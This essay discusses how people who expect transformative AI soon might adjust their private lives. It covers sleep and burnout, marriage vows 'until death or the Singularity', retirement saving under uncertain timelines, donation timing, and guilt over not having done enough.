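In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) considers which parts of ordinary life people who can affect AI can sensibly suspend. Someone who skips meals, sleep or exercise, runs up credit card debt or calls in favours gets more done now and less later. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future, and thinks it makes sense only in short emergencies. An engineer with five hours to stop an attack on a hospital's computers should stay up, but if she had a year, she would get more done by sleeping normally.

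Some sacrifices in private life do harm quickly. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and his colleagues had people spend six hours a night in bed for two weeks. By the end, they did about as badly on a test of attention as people who had just missed a night's sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. An engineer who cut her sleep to work on AI safety could be working badly within two weeks without noticing.

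It also matters whether a person knows what would help. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly how working overtime would help. Salamon doesn't think anyone understands AI risk that well. She wouldn't be too surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty. When people don't know what will help, she would rather they keep what makes them generally capable, such as friendships, varied skills and a habit of telling the truth. She suspects that many people who are exhausting themselves over AI would contribute at least as much, even within five years, if they did this instead.

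So the engineer could neglect her garden for a month before a safety deadline, or give up her Portuguese lessons for a year. She shouldn't give up sleep, friends or visits to her father for years at a time.

Habits formed in an emergency can be hard to drop. People told Salamon that after joining effective altruism they could no longer enjoy sitting on a beach with friends and doing nothing, even on days they had set aside for it. Around 2016, Salamon herself wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected transformative AI soon and thought she could help make it safe. She questioned herself carefully and consulted people she trusted, most of whom thought the plan sound. Over time she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything, which probably didn't help her work on AI safety.

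This is one person's account, and she can't know how she would have felt if she had had the child. A reader, Rob Bensinger, objected that AI and daily life belong to the same world. He argued that a parent who wants her children to go to college should save for the fees and also look for ways to stop AI from killing them before they get there. He added that many people need the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves. But her story made him more sympathetic to her view about children.

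Salamon agrees that the thought of a catastrophe can wake people up. It might prompt the engineer to settle an old quarrel or see more of her friends. Salamon would distinguish this from harmful urgency by looking at how people live. The alarm has probably done them good if they exercise, keep their homes pleasant and are still curious about new things, but probably not if they live on stimulants and never have time to read a book.

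### Until death or the Singularity

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI taking over the world, applied her forecasts to marriage in *Til death or the Singularity* (2026). She thinks there will probably be millions or billions of AI agents within seven or eight years, each better than the best humans at everything. These agents would then invent new technology extremely fast, in what people call the Singularity. Cotra is 31 and thinks there is a one in six chance that AI will kill her before she turns 40. That is about 2% a year, roughly an American man's risk of dying in his late sixties. If she survives, she thinks she will probably be able to stop ageing, and perhaps copy her mind onto a computer.

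Cotra therefore estimates that a couple who marry today can expect about ten years of marriage. She suggests that they promise to stay together until death or the Singularity, and then work out what their new lives should look like. Marriage gives a couple little guidance if one of them wants to become software and the other doesn't, or if an adviser who is nearly always right tells one of them to leave. Some people who expect extremely long lives vow to stay together until the stars burn out, which she thinks is silly.

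The length of such a marriage is a problem, but not the main one. The historian Lawrence Stone estimated that in early modern England, death typically ended a marriage within about twenty years, yet couples who now reach their fiftieth anniversary don't think their vows expired partway through. But on Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, a vow until death would last 28 times as long as those fifty years, and the spouses might have changed beyond recognition.

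One objection to Cotra's vow is that couples promise to stay together "for worse" because they can't foresee what will happen. If a man loses his job and his sense of purpose because of AI, a promise that ends at the Singularity would end just when he most needs his wife. Nobody will announce when the Singularity has happened either, so a spouse who wants to leave might decide that it already has.

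Cotra also considers a stronger promise, in which the partners commit to each other for one subjective lifespan, for instance fifty years as they experience them. This would make the marriage about as long as an ordinary one if both survived. But a wife who wanted to become software would give up a great deal by staying human for fifty years to suit her husband. A couple could instead promise to make such decisions together, and not to separate in the first few years of upheaval.

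Cotra thinks a marriage can be worthwhile even if it is short. She compares hers to a wedding before a war and is grateful to have a hand to hold. Most promises come due too soon for transformative AI to affect them. The engineer, for example, promised to move home next spring, and her father's mind is very unlikely to have been uploaded to a computer by then.

### Working fast and living slowly

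Sarah, who writes the blog Longer Ramblings, tries to keep short AI timelines out of her private life. She describes a Fast World, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, where there will always be another year. She thinks people working on AI risk should act as if they live in the Fast World when they work and in the Slow World the rest of the time.

Sarah's main reason is that she wants to share other people's lives fully. When a friend gets engaged, being happy for her means imagining decades of marriage, and when someone dies, grieving means imagining decades without them. Sarah fears that believing in short timelines would make both the happiness and the grief feel smaller. She also worries about arrogance. People who expect the Singularity can start to pity teenagers on their way to school and colleagues with five-year plans, as though they were swimmers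 who hadn't seen an approaching tsunami. And people who think they have little time left may spend money, drink or sleep with someone in ways they later regret.

Sarah admits that this is a form of denial, and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Given Yudkowsky's warning about self-deception, this has a serious downside, and it may be unnecessary. Wedding guests know that many marriages end in divorce, and they can still be wholeheartedly happy for the couple. The engineer can be just as happy for a friend without changing her forecast, though she has to keep it out of her toast.

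### A 30% chance within five years

Mowshowitz repeats a story that the staff of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Elon Musk has said that AI will make saving for retirement obsolete. Olivia Mitchell, an economist at Wharton, calls this advice risky in the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

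Suppose the engineer is 35 and puts $15,000 a year into a pension she will draw at 65. She thinks there is a 30% chance of transformative AI within five years, and assumes for now that her savings would then be useless because everyone would be either dead or rich. Should she stop contributing for those five years?

If she keeps saving and AI arrives, she will have gone without $75,000 of spending. If she stops and the world stays normal, she will have had that money to spend but will have less at 65. At 5% annual growth after inflation, the missing contributions would have been worth about $83,000 after five years and $281,000 by 65, more than a quarter of her pension. She could make up the difference by saving an extra $5,900 a year from 40 to 65.

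If she values a dollar equally at any age, she should stop saving only if her chance of a normal retirement is below $75,000 ÷ $281,000, or about 27%. If transformation could come only in the next five years, that chance would be 70%, and she should keep saving because she would be exchanging $75,000 now for an expected $196,000 later. But if each later five-year period also brings a 30% chance of transformation, her chance of reaching 65 in a normal world, thirty years from now, is only 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and the expected amount falls to $33,000. Her decision therefore depends on what she expects in the 2030s and 2040s, about which she knows even less than she does about the next five years.

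She loses about $121,000 in expectation if she wrongly stops saving when the chance was really 70%, and about $42,000 if she wrongly saves when it was really 12%. That second loss assumes she leaves the money alone until she is 65, which she doesn't have to do. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, explains in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that American retirement accounts are less restrictive than people think. With some types, savers can withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty, though they may have to leave their employer first. Mowshowitz puts the usual penalty for emptying an account early at 10%, plus tax.

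So she can save this year and check the forecasts again next year. If she later becomes sure that the end is near, she can withdraw the money and spend it. Her main risk is that AI arrives within five years with too little warning for her to spend it. Her expected loss from this is at most 30% of $75,000, or $22,500. Reversible choices like this one are often better when forecasts are poor, because she can act on what she learns later at a modest cost.

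Assuming that savings would be useless also makes stopping look better than it is. She might lose her job to AI and get no income to replace it, and then $83,000 would be extremely useful. The AI boom might also fail. In a column for Advisor Perspectives (2026), Allison Schrager points out that share prices could then stay low for years while the government collected less tax to pay for old people's benefits.

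As a simple compromise, Denkenberger (2025) suggests in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* multiplying normal savings by the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. The engineer would save $10,500 a year if that chance is 70% and about $1,800 if it is 12%. Denkenberger thinks the right amount is probably somewhat higher, especially for people who may soon lose their jobs to AI or whose employers match their contributions. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* similarly accepts saving less, but not nothing, because reaching old age with no savings is so much worse than having a bit less than planned.

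In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Kaufman reaches much the same conclusion without calculations. He expects serious changes within a few years, but if they make everyone rich or kill everyone, his household budget won't have mattered. His private choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet, so he mostly plans for that. He still saves for retirement and agrees to play at dances a year ahead, but he suspects that buying solar panels was a mistake because he can't easily get the money back.

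### When waiting closes the option

Waiting isn't always reversible, even though it feels as if nothing has been decided. Salamon thought she was postponing a child, but a woman who waits ten years for the Singularity may find that she has chosen not to have one. Mowshowitz advises nearly everyone who wants children to have them, and says he would consider changing this advice only for the very few people who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger. The engineer can't count on being able to postpone time with her father either. She can catch up on her pension when she is 45, but he would be 89 by then.

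Keeping her options open can also defeat the purpose of a promise. Her father can't decide whether to sell his house if she says only that she will probably move home.

Giving to charity is harder to classify, because the engineer can't take a gift back, but if she waits she may miss the years when it would do the most good. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that money stops mattering at the Singularity and would ideally give equal amounts every year until then. Since nobody knows the date, he divides the money between the possible dates according to their probabilities. Suppose the engineer has $50,000 to give, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the Singularity comes in five years and a 70% chance that it comes in 25. She would spread $15,000 over five years and $35,000 over 25, giving $4,400 a year for the first five years and $1,400 a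 year afterwards. Dickens advises recalculating before each gift.

The stakes are larger for billionaires. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill argues that donors who take transformative AI seriously could multiply their money by 10 to 100 through investing, and should give most of it away once AI is rapidly speeding up research. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, says he estimated that a large donor might give 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. She would give 30–50%. She expects other donors' AI shares to rise just as fast, and many of those donors can't sell theirs yet. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's giving. If that donor waited for the money to grow to $10 billion, the donors who can't sell yet would have started giving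 too. Carol N puts their future giving at $100 billion a year at today's prices, or $1 trillion after the same tenfold growth, so the first donor's share would fall to about 1%. New charities also need years to learn their work, and people may have lost control of events by the time MacAskill wants to spend.

Carol N is more persuasive if the main danger is extinction, because nobody can spend money to prevent it afterwards. MacAskill's advice makes more sense if humanity will probably survive and donors could then do more to make its future excellent. The engineer can't settle which of them is right by spending her $50,000, but Dickens's method at least stops her from betting all of it on one date.

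### Have I done enough?

The engineer may later feel that she should have done more, however she spends her money and time. A researcher who helped lead METR's project on time horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has written about feeling this way after more than a decade in AI safety, including early work on testing models for dangerous abilities. The researcher still feels far short of what was possible and fears that disappointment may be all that is left at the end.

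The researcher often thinks of a saying, sometimes attributed to Longfellow, that we judge ourselves by what we feel able to do while others judge us by what we have done. People who measure themselves against everything they can imagine doing will always fall short. But the researcher finds some hope in it, because people looking back from the future will count things we haven't done yet. The essay also retells a story about Rabbi Zusya, who feared that God would ask why he hadn't been Zusya, not why he hadn't been Moses.

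One commenter expected that our successors, if they become superintelligent, would know exactly who helped and who nearly ruined everything, but would condemn us no more than we condemn our four-legged ancestors.

The comparison is weak, because those ancestors couldn't ask themselves whether to keep a promise, and we can. Adults understand far more than a ten-year-old does, and they still think she was wrong to push her brother down the stairs, though they blame her less than they would an adult. Even if the commenter is right about the future, the engineer's duties stay the same, because her father will still need help this winter. The comment may be useful to people who work mainly to impress future generations, since they could stop worrying about how important they will look.

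The engineer also needs a standard that she can use before she knows how things turn out. If AI transforms the world in 2029, her pension payments will look foolish, and if it does so in 2060, she may regret every weekend she spent at work. Neither result would show that she chose badly, because an event with a 30% chance will sometimes happen. Even under a very demanding morality, she is only obliged to do what she can with the knowledge and strength she has. By that standard, she needn't blame herself for failing to make AI safe, but she should if she goes a month without phoning her father because her work seems too important.
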